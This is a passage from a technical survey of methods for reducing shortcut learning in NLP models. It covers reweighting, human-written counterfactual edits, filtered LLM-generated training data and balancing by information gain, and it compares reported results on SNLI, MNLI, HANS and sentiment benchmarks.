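Recent papers still test these methods mostly on small models. *DBR* uses BERT-base, and Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model with 14 million parameters on SNLI. Accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method reweights examples, giving less weight to any on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, even if that model is wrong. These confident errors are the clearest counterexamples to the shortcut, and the small drop in agreement does not establish that the trained model does better where the shortcut fails.

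Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, report poor results for three related methods that emphasize hard examples or learn from a biased model's failures. They tested a model with 3.2 million parameters on three artificial reasoning tasks, where a shortcut rule produced 70% of the training labels. Ordinary training scored 68.8% overall and 19.4% on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The three methods scored 67.9 to 69.0% overall and 18.2 to 19.4% on those examples. Cao and colleagues' own method reached 92.5% and 87.9%, but it guides training with validation examples that all follow the true rule. Training labels that contradict the true rule are errors in this set-up, which makes the problem harsher than a shortcut in correctly labeled data.

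Larger models still rely on shortcuts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored low on the HANS non-entailment examples in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) finds that larger models perform better when several shortcuts occur together, but that even a model with about 200 billion parameters is far from robust. The remedies it tests change the prompt rather than the training.

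*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about naming shortcuts in advance. Razor, a debiasing method based on prior knowledge of the shortcut, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS and usually did worse on tests of general ability. The paper's own method, which identifies shortcuts automatically, improved results on both HANS and PAWS and maintained performance on the original data.

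None of these studies trains a model with billions of parameters against a shortcut-only model. A 2019 comparison by He and colleagues suggests that a stronger main model might lose less accuracy on the original test set, since BERT lost far less than the two older networks. But a stronger main model may also need a different weak model, and the experiment with the 41-million-parameter weak model shows how bad the results can be when the two are poorly matched.

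## Adding counterfactual examples written by people

Reweighting cannot help when the training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, but people can create them by editing existing examples. Researchers call the result *counterfactually augmented data*.

### Two kinds of edit

The label-changing and shortcut-changing edits used to test models can also be used to train them. For example, one film review called a scene one of the "worst" in a sports movie and gave 3 stars out of 10. In a label-changing edit, an editor made the review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

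Changing "the doctor ran because he is late" to "the doctor ran because she is late" is a shortcut-changing edit, since a classifier that predicts occupations should give the same answer for both. The early form of the method swapped gendered words like this. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a 2018 program by Kaiji Lu and others that made the swaps automatically. The program did not change names, so a man's name could end up beside "she". Later programs also swapped first names or handled languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish and Hebrew.

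Both kinds of edit can balance the data. Suppose 100 film reviews contain the word "horror", and 90 of them are negative. Editing a copy of each to reverse its label adds 90 positive and 10 negative reviews that still contain "horror", so the word now occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. Suppose another 100 reviews contain "romantic", and 90 of those are positive. Swapping the two words in copies of all 200 original reviews, without changing any label, also leaves each word in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews.

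After a label-changing edit, everything the editor left alone occurs equally often with both labels. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, but any real evidence that editors leave alone also stops predicting the label. A shortcut-changing edit affects only the feature that someone chose to change, so the real evidence and any other shortcuts still predict the label.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes a label-changing edit as an intervention on the label. The editor simulates the text that the new label would have caused, holding everything else constant. The results below depend largely on how closely human editors match that ideal.

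### Editing film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues collected label-changing edits for two tasks. For sentiment, they sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, and asked two crowd workers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review. This gave them 1,707 edited reviews for training and 488 for testing.

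For natural language inference, they started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels without changing the premise, and in a separate task rewrote the premise without changing the hypothesis. Each original pair therefore has four edited versions. One worker changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts a premise about students in a lecture hall. Three other workers checked the label of every new pair, and about 9% of the data failed the checks. The training set has 6,664 edited pairs. Workers received $0.65 per revision and spent roughly four or five minutes on each, and the whole study cost $10,778.

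The table shows BERT's accuracy. The rows with equal amounts of original data separate the effect of the edits from the effect of having more examples.

| Task | Training data | Original test set | Edited test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| | 1,700 edits | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| | Both (3,400) | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| | 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| | 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
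| | 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| Inference | 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 49.6% |
| | 6,600 edits | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| | Both (8,300) | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| | 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| | 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training BERT on a mix of originals and edits lowers its accuracy by 1.7 points on the original reviews and raises it by 9.0 on the edited ones. For natural language inference, accuracy falls by 4.3 points on the original examples and rises by 11.7 on the edited ones. Of the five sentiment models in the study, BERT and a linear classifier lost accuracy on the original test set, while the other three gained between 1.1 and 3.7 points. Adding the edits to 19,000 original reviews did not lower BERT's accuracy on the original test set.

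Some of the loss on inference probably comes from removing a shortcut. When a worker edits only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, so the hypothesis alone no longer predicts the label. A recurrent network that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original test set after training on 8,300 originals, but 44.0% after training on a mix of originals and edits of the same size. BERT also learns less about ordinary SNLI pairs from the edits than from new pairs. Adding 6,600 edits to the original 1,670 pairs raised its accuracy on the original test set by 1.3 points, while adding the same number of new pairs raised it by 5.6. These scores cannot show how much of that difference comes from the lost shortcut and how much from the edits' repetitiveness.

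The gains on the edited test sets need some caution too, because the same process produced the edited training data. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits have a recognizable style that a model can learn. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Training on originals and edits, rather than on the same number of originals alone, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

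### Edits compared with new examples

If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, a fair comparison uses an unedited training set of the same size. If edits are cheaper, the same money buys more of them. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) studied this with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowd workers changed up to four words in a question to reverse its answer, and were encouraged to keep editing until RoBERTa had low confidence in the correct answer. Other workers checked the results. The final dataset has 17,000 questions based on 4,000 originals.

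If an edit costs r times as much as a new question, and each original comes with c − 1 edits, a budget that would pay for b new questions buys b / (1 + (c − 1)r) groups of c questions. With b = 1,500 and c = 4, that is 375 groups (1,500 questions) if edits cost as much as new questions, and 750 groups (3,000 questions) if they cost a third as much.

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on such datasets. When an edited question cost 60% as much as a new one (r = 0.6), training with edits made the model about 9% more accurate on questions that experts had altered and 4.5% more accurate on questions from another dataset, and the model mostly kept its performance on the original BoolQ test set. When the costs were equal (r = 1), both training sets had the same number of questions, and training with edits gave about the same results as training without them. The benefit therefore came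 from getting more questions for the same money. They paid $0.20 per edited question and estimate a new one typically costs $0.60, but other researchers have found that edits and new examples take similar time.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the equal-size comparison for inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on three training sets: the 8,300 originals and edits from Kaushik and colleagues, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They sampled the ordinary set five times and trained 20 models per set with varying settings. They tested all the models on the MNLI development set, whose sentences come from different sources.

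The models trained with edits did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues link this to how varied the text is. The data with edits contain 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data and 21,500 in the originals alone. An edited sentence repeats most of its original, so it adds fewer new sequences than an entirely new sentence does.

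One probing dataset appends "and false is not true" to each MNLI hypothesis, which adds a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained with the edits did worse on this dataset than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, even though they had seen five times as much data. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. On HANS, their models consistently scored below 3%, too low to show whether the edits weakened the overlap shortcut.

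### When editors make too few kinds of change

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirmed this suspicion. Compared with the original data, the edited data has a larger share of contradiction labels among hypotheses that contain a negation, and a larger share of entailment labels among pairs with high word overlap. Editors who need a contradiction often add "not", as the crowd workers who wrote SNLI did. On the test with the appended phrase, models trained with edits scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On real MNLI pairs where a negation does not signal contradiction, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%.

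Joshi and He also explain why edits can fail even when they add no shortcut. In their model, a text has several real features and a shortcut, all of which predict the label. If editors reverse every real feature along with the label, the best linear predictor ignores the shortcut. If they reverse only some, the predictor also ignores the real features they left alone, because those features, like the shortcut, stay the same when the label is reversed. Joshi and He prove that the error can then be larger than with no edits if the edited features carry too little of the real signal.

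In an invented example, two real signals, A and B, match the correct label 70% and 80% of the time, and a shortcut matches it 75% of the time. All three are independent given the label. The best predictor for the original data then picks the label that at least two of the three support.

| Edits in the training data | Best predictor | Shortcut right 75% of the time (original data) | Shortcut right 50% | Shortcut right 25% |
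|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority of A, B and the shortcut | 84.5% | 75% | 65.5% |
| Reverse A only | A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Reverse A and B | B when the two conflict | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the edits reverse both real signals, accuracy on the original test set falls by 4.5 points, an unavoidable result of dropping the shortcut. When they reverse only A, accuracy falls by another 10 points because the predictor also drops B. A predictor trained on such edits is stable, but it beats the one trained without edits only when the shortcut becomes clearly misleading.

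To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as replacing a word, inserting words or changing a quantity. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. The first row below is for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
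|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on replaced words improves accuracy on replaced words by 4.5 points and lowers it on every other type of edit. Training on inserted words lowers accuracy on changed negations by more than 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transfers better to other types of edit, probably because that category is broad and covers some of the others. The pattern is weaker on BoolQ, where training on replaced words also raised accuracy on changed quantities, from 61.0% to 70.8%.

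Counterfactual examples help more when they include more types of edit. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose with each increase in variety. With every type included, the model did better than one trained on ordinary pairs. This advantage held only below about 2,000 examples, because further edits mostly repeated the same kinds of change while more ordinary data kept adding new kinds of evidence.

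The benefit also depends on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training with edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, but this difference is within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which has more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the few useful examples in ordinary data, so edits add less.

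### Theory of shortcut-changing edits

Edits that change the shortcut avoid the problem of unedited evidence because they leave the real signal alone. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, argue that such edits can also need fewer examples than reweighting. Their main example resembles the earlier one about hospital records, but the shortcut is the writing style of caregivers who see more patients with a given condition. The ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it, which would make style independent of the condition.

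Reweighting aims for the same balance but relies on the rare notes that break the pattern. In its error bound, the number of examples is in effect divided by a measure of how strongly caregiver and condition depend on each other. This is the problem of effective sample size from the previous section. For edited data, Feder and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error on the edited training data + √(log(1/δ) / N) + edit distance + mismatch

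Here N is the number of original examples. The edit distance is the average difference between the edited notes and what the other caregivers would have written. The mismatch is the extra error from choosing the best classifier for the edited data instead of the best one for truly balanced data. With perfect edits, both terms are zero and all N examples count fully, no matter how strong the shortcut is.

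Imperfect edits add an error that more data does not remove. Reweighting does not add this error, so with enough examples it can outperform inaccurate editing. In a simulation with a strong shortcut, however, edits that moved the shortcut only about a fifth of the way to its new value still outperformed reweighting.

Feder and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,755 restaurant reviews, in which they made mentions of food correlate with the rating. A language model, not people, wrote the edited reviews. When the correlation changed at test time, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with the edited reviews. On the unmodified dataset, the scores were 85%, 84% and 84%. The unmodified data lacked the planted correlation, so the one-point difference does not show how much accuracy a model would lose where the shortcut still works.

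Accurate edits are hard to write, partly because the editor has to guess how the text came about. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies editors who always assume the most likely explanation. Its example is again a model that predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore the customer's opinion of the product. Nine in ten customers are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about those they dislike. The rest are sarcastic and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about those they like.

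Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based on the most likely explanation of a text do not guarantee counterfactual invariance. For example, an editor might see a positive review and assume that a sincere customer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time. To show the opposite opinion, the editor writes a negative version. But a sarcastic customer with the opposite opinion would have written a neutral version, which the editor never writes. A model trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it can still treat neutral ones differently. The paper proposes giving editors several plausible explanations to work from.

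The result concerns what the edits guarantee, and Mouli and colleagues do not measure how often real editors cause this problem. In their example, adding neutral reviews to the training data also closes the gap. Only a sarcastic customer who liked the product would write a neutral review, so reversing the opinion produces a positive review and links the two tones.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the edited examples are compared with. Adding them to a small dataset usually helps, because it also adds data. Whether they help more than the same number of new examples depends on how much of the evidence that actually determines the label the editors change.

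Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, turn this into a condition. Let e, u and s be the squared weights that an ideal linear classifier for the original data gives to the edited evidence, the unedited evidence and the shortcut. Training with edits brings the classifier closer to one that uses all the real evidence and no shortcut if

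u / e < s / (e + u).

Edits therefore help when the shortcut is strong and editors leave little real evidence unchanged. Fan and colleagues argue that this is more likely in sentiment analysis, where a few opinion words often determine the label. In inference, changing a verb, number, place or negation can reverse the answer, and one edit usually changes only one of these. This fits the results so far, in which edits beat equal amounts of ordinary data on reviews from new sources but not on MNLI.

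Even in sentiment analysis, editors tend to change words but keep the sentence structure. One positive test review reads "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on original reviews gave it a 99% probability of being positive. When trained with edited reviews, RoBERTa narrowly classified it as negative, which suggests that the model gave too much weight to "predictable" and too little to "but".

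It is not fully settled whether edits improve models more than an equal amount of ordinary data. Fan and colleagues report that they generally do, even for inference, except with an older recurrent network. In a shorter paper from the same year, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, they conclude more cautiously that edits do not always do better. Their results also differ on whether edits raise or lower accuracy on the original test set of film reviews. BERT trained with edits gets 88.9% in the shorter paper and 84.7% in the longer one, while the baseline without edits gets 85.2% in both.

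For RoBERTa on natural language inference, adding the edited examples lowered accuracy on the original SNLI test set from 83.8% to 80.2%, although the training set became five times as large. Average accuracy on MNLI rose from 67.9% to 71.0%. Fan and colleagues then added two training penalties. One favors features that predict the label in the same way in the original and edited data. The other makes an original and its edit more alike in the parts of the model's representation that do not affect the prediction. With both penalties, RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 82.5% on SNLI, recovering part of the loss, and to 72.7% on MNLI. The same penalties lowered BERT's SNLI accuracy from 79.2% to 77.0%.

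Human edits still do well in recent comparisons. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) found that adding them raised accuracy on original film reviews from 77.9% to 92.7%. On SNLI, edited hypotheses raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, but edited premises raised it only to 42.3%. These comparisons have no control with the same amount of training data, so they do not separate the effect of the edits from that of the extra data. Edits written by language models are cheaper than human edits, but *Macro* (2026) reports that poor ones lower accuracy on the original test set.

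## Generating and rebalancing training data with language models

Paid editors are slow and tend to make the same few kinds of change. Language models can write or rewrite hundreds of thousands of examples, but a model trained to generate examples from a dataset also learns the dataset's shortcuts. Researchers therefore either discard the generated examples that would strengthen a shortcut or tell the model what to change.

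### Generating sentence pairs and filtering them

The 2022 method in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* changes only the training data, so any model can be trained on the result. It has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early text generator, on SNLI or MNLI until it could write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order.
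2. Many of its hypotheses did not fit their labels, so they also trained it to give each real hypothesis a low probability when the label before it was wrong.
3. RoBERTa-large, trained on the original data, scored each new pair, and they dropped pairs whose label it considered unlikely.
4. A statistical filter rejected pairs that would strengthen the link between a simple feature and a label.

The filter measures each link with a z-statistic:

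z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of pairs that contain the feature, p̂ is the share of those pairs that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information, which is 1/3 with three labels. If a word occurs in 300 pairs and 40% of them are contradictions, z is about 2.4, which could arise by chance when thousands of words are tested. If the word occurs in 30,000 pairs and the share is still 40%, z is about 24.

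The features are single words, word pairs, the length of the hypothesis (alone and relative to the premise), word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. After each batch of data, the filter recalculates z on the pairs accepted so far and lists the features most strongly linked to each label. It then rejects any new pair that has both a listed feature and the label linked to it. If "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction, for example, the filter rejects further contradictions that contain "sleeping" but can still accept entailments that contain it.

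The filter rejected about 85% of the output from a GPT-2 generator trained on SNLI without further guidance. Adding that output unfiltered would have strengthened the shortcuts, so the researchers retrained the generator to avoid the words that had caused rejections.

They then built several new training sets. One adds filtered generated pairs to the original data, and another also filters the original data. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

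| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI (matched) | MNLI-hard (matched) | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.45% | 80.34% | 84.11% | 75.88% | 54.36% |
| Original plus filtered generated pairs | 90.67% | 81.78% | 85.12% | 78.60% | 62.57% |
| Original and generated pairs, both filtered | 88.08% | 82.82% | 83.41% | 79.19% | 67.69% |

Filtering both the original and the generated data gives the largest gain on HANS, 13.33 points, but lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on MNLI and 2.4 on SNLI. Leaving the original data unfiltered avoids this loss but keeps its shortcuts, and the HANS gain is smaller. Both new MNLI training sets have about 744,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the original, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

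The 13-point gain also starts from the unusually low baseline noted earlier, and the final score of 67.69% is close to what product of experts achieved in other studies. The two approaches can be combined. Adding the pairs to the original MNLI training data raised product of experts from 84.69% to 85.38% on MNLI and from 63.40% to 68.75% on HANS.

Stronger models gained less. When the original data was kept, the HANS gain was 8.2 points for BERT, 5.0 for RoBERTa-base and 2.9 for RoBERTa-large (from 75.74% to 78.65%). On MNLI-hard, the gain shrank from about 2.6 points for BERT to 0.25 for RoBERTa-large. The comparison of larger models covers only probing datasets, so it doesn't show whether those models lost accuracy on the original test set.

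### Adding a concept to texts with the rarer label

A filter that counts words can miss a shortcut spread across many words. For example, most Yelp reviews that mention food are positive, so a model can learn to link food with positive sentiment from words like "salsa" and "burger", then apply that link to "Thai steak", which was not in its training data. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ChatGPT to label which texts mention a concept such as food, music or price. ChatGPT's labels matched human labels for "service" in restaurant reviews 90.4% of the time.

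To measure reliance on a concept, Zhou and colleagues compare accuracy on texts with and without it, separately for each label:

bias = (accuracy gain from the concept on positive texts) − (accuracy gain from the concept on negative texts)

Suppose that mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 92% to 88%. The bias is then 5 − (−4) = 9 points. Average accuracy barely changes, because the loss on negative reviews offsets most of the gain on positive ones.

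One way to balance the data is to take texts that have the rarer label and lack the concept, and ask ChatGPT to add the concept without changing the sentiment. In one example, a reviewer was disappointed by a zoo, and ChatGPT added a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices. This shortcut-changing edit gives the model a negative review that mentions food.

They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on eight combinations of concept and dataset. The average size of the bias fell from 4.90 to 2.74 points. Discarding texts with the more common label reduced it only to 3.43, and masking the ten words most typical of each concept left it at about 4.4. The bias for "music" in film reviews fell from 12.07 to 4.05, but for "style" in shoe reviews it fell only from 11.56 to 9.16.

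Accuracy on texts with the concept rose from 79.24% to 80.38%, and accuracy on the other texts stayed at about 79%. Both were measured on test subsets with equal numbers of each label, where mentioning food or music no longer predicts the label. The results therefore do not show how the method affects accuracy on the original test set, where such mentions still predict the label.

### Rewriting data until a shortcut carries no information

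Balancing needs a stopping rule. *Information gain* provides one, because it measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. For a label Y and a feature B,

H(Y) = − Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | B) is the average uncertainty that remains once the feature is known. Take 100 film reviews, half of them positive, with the word "not" as the feature:

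| Dataset | Reviews with "not" | Reviews without "not" | H(Y) | H(Y given "not") | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 45 negative, 5 positive | 5 negative, 45 positive | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Balanced | 25 negative, 25 positive | 25 negative, 25 positive | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the biased data, knowing whether "not" occurs leaves a 90/10 split between the sentiment labels, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. In the balanced data it leaves a 50/50 split, so the word doesn't help predict sentiment. Balancing the data takes 40 rewrites, which add "not" to 20 positive reviews and remove it from 20 negative ones without changing their sentiment.

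*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) applies this rule to instruction-tuning data, the question-and-answer examples that teach a language model to follow instructions. The method, ICD, first fine-tunes a model on the original data and automatically finds features the model has wrongly learned to rely on. It then counts the answers for each value of each feature and calculates the fewest rewrites that would make all answers equally common. The language model does the rewriting itself and can, for instance, add a negation to a positive review by replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget". If a rewrite lacks the intended feature, the model tries again, up to three times. ICD then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rewritten data.

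The training data included 10,000 examples each from MNLI, QQP and three other datasets. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote examples, and both Llama and Gemma 2 9B were then fine-tuned on the resulting data.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 84.3% | 69.4% | 86.3% | 62.2% |
| | Rewritten | 83.8% | 72.3% | 85.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 76.2% | 65.5% | 87.0% | 57.1% |
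| | Rewritten | 75.7% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 60.5% |

In the table, every score on an original test set falls by 0.5 or 0.6 points, and every score on a probing dataset rises by 1.5 to 3.4 points. The drops on QQP are several times the variation between runs, while those on MNLI are closer in size to that variation. On the three original test sets not in the table, which cover sentiment and question answering, scores change by 0.3 points or less. Gemma's gains show that data rewritten by one model can help another.

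Llama's accuracy on SNLI, which was not in the training data, rose from 71.2% to 75.2%. This gain is larger than the one on HANS and suggests that the features removed included some that HANS was not built to expose.

### Replacing familiar events with letters

Some shortcuts come from pretraining rather than from the labelled data. A model pretrained on many texts about smoking and cancer may answer a logic question about them using associations from those texts instead of the rules in the question. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) removes the familiar content. GPT-4o-mini replaces the events in each question with placeholders, which are then replaced with randomly chosen capital letters. The event "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". Because the letters change from question to question, no letter can become a new shortcut.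 The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, is trained on the converted questions, and test questions are converted in the same way.

They used two benchmarks with yes-or-no answers. PrOntoQA questions are about whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules, and CLadder questions are formal questions about cause and effect. Each benchmark has an original version that agrees with common sense and an "anti-sense" version that swaps events to create unlikely combinations. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the original version, then on the anti-sense version.

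| Benchmark and training target | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Events replaced by letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, answer only | 100 | 99.75 / 61.50 | 89.00 / 83.75 |
| PrOntoQA, answer only | 200 | 100.00 / 62.50 | 92.75 / 86.75 |
| PrOntoQA, answer only | 90% of the data | 100.00 / 58.00 | 99.25 / 91.50 |
| CLadder, answer only | 100 | 67.60 / 60.10 | 67.21 / 64.42 |
| CLadder, reasoning and answer | 100 | 67.98 / 68.85 | 75.96 / 77.98 |
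| CLadder, reasoning and answer | 90% of the data | 95.38 / 95.67 | 93.08 / 94.62 |

With 100 PrOntoQA examples, the conversion lowers accuracy by 10.75 points on the original version and raises it by 22.25 on the anti-sense one. With 90% of the data, the loss shrinks to 0.75 points and the gain grows to 33.5. Most of the loss at 100 examples therefore came from having too little data to learn the logic without familiar content. Gui and Ji describe the losses as consistently within 3%, which holds here except on PrOntoQA with 100 or 200 examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, more data did not improve accuracy on the anti-sense questions.

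The results differ on CLadder, where the conversion raises both scores by eight or nine points when the model learns to write out its reasoning from 100 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on 90% of the data does equally well on both versions, so there is no sign of a shortcut that works on only one of them. Adding the conversion in that setting lowers both scores slightly. The conversion also requires a call to a second language model for every test question.

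### Changing the label and keeping the suspected shortcut

Label-changing edits balance the data only if they leave the shortcut in place. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote among classifiers to choose which words should stay. It trains several classifiers on the task and uses a standard technique to list the words that most influence each one's predictions. It treats words listed for a majority of classifiers as real evidence and words listed for only a minority as possible shortcuts.

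A language model breaks the text into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The model rewrites triples that contain real evidence so that they fit a different label, but does not rewrite those that may contain shortcuts. Some of the remaining triples are then shuffled or deleted, and the model turns the set back into text. The new text can differ from the original in structure as well as in a few words, which addresses the lack of variety in human edits.

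A shortcut that most classifiers learn will pass the vote as real evidence. In SNLI, "nobody" almost always signals contradiction, so a majority of classifiers may rely on it. The method would then rewrite "nobody" along with the label and leave the correlation intact.

With CoBA's data, BERT's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 90.1% on SNLI and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. The MNLI score is six points above the best result for BERT in the table of filtered data. Removing a shortcut cannot by itself explain such a rise, because the shortcut still works on the original test set.

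With CoBA, BERT's accuracy on the human-edited test sets of Kaushik and colleagues rose from 52.3% to 87.2% for film reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% for natural language inference. The 52.3% baseline is surprisingly low, since Kaushik and colleagues' own BERT scored 88.3% on edited reviews after training on 19,000 unedited ones. AutoCAD, an earlier automatic editing method, reached 86.1% on reviews and 75.6% on inference in the same comparison, 1.1 and 0.2 points below CoBA.

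Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced* Sampling, chooses the shortcuts by counting. Each two-word phrase in SNLI hypotheses gets the score

log(number of times the phrase occurs with the label) × log[ P(label | phrase) / P(label) ]

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8.3. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of those are in contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. Without the first logarithm, "in the" would top the list because it is so frequent.

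GPT-5-mini then edits the premise of pairs that contain one of the top 20 phrases, so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. For example, it changes a premise about boys jumping on a trampoline so that they are inside, which makes "The boys are outside" a contradiction. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must both approve each edit. After editing, each phrase occurs equally often with its old label and a new one. In the edited test data, the probability of contradiction given "nobody is" falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

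For the main model, Román Jaimes took ELECTRA-Small, already trained on SNLI, and fine-tuned it further in two ways. One used only the 14,631 edited pairs and their originals. The other, *dynamic balanced sampling*, added an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs and drew a new sample of them for each of three passes. Consistency is the share of original-and-edit pairs in which the model labels both examples correctly.

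| Training | SNLI | Edited test set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then edits and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, plus fresh SNLI samples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Adding ordinary pairs recovers 4.3 of the 5.3 points lost on SNLI without lowering consistency, so most of the loss came from the training procedure. Román Jaimes attributes this loss to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. The label balance may also have contributed, since only a sixth of the edited data is neutral, compared with a third of SNLI, and a model trained only on the edited data may predict "neutral" too rarely.

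The edited test set has 468 original-and-edit pairs made with the same generator and judges as the training data. A model could score higher on it partly by learning GPT-5-mini's editing style, and there are no scores on an independent probing dataset such as HANS.

### How any word can become an artifact

All these methods target a limited list of features. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that such a list can never be complete. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so the label depends only on how features combine. They argue that language understanding should be tested this way. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or follow "not".

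Their model of how correlations enter a dataset starts with a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example combines a certain word with the negative label, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with that word, the share of positive ones is then

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0, the share is 50%. If the writer discards one in ten (r = 0.1), the share is 1/1.9, or 52.6%. That share gives z = 1.7 in 1,000 examples with the word, which is unremarkable, but z = 5.3 in 10,000, which is significant even after correcting for testing 28,000 different words. Any slight preference about a word therefore becomes a detectable artifact once the dataset is large enough, and collecting more data in the same way does not remove it.

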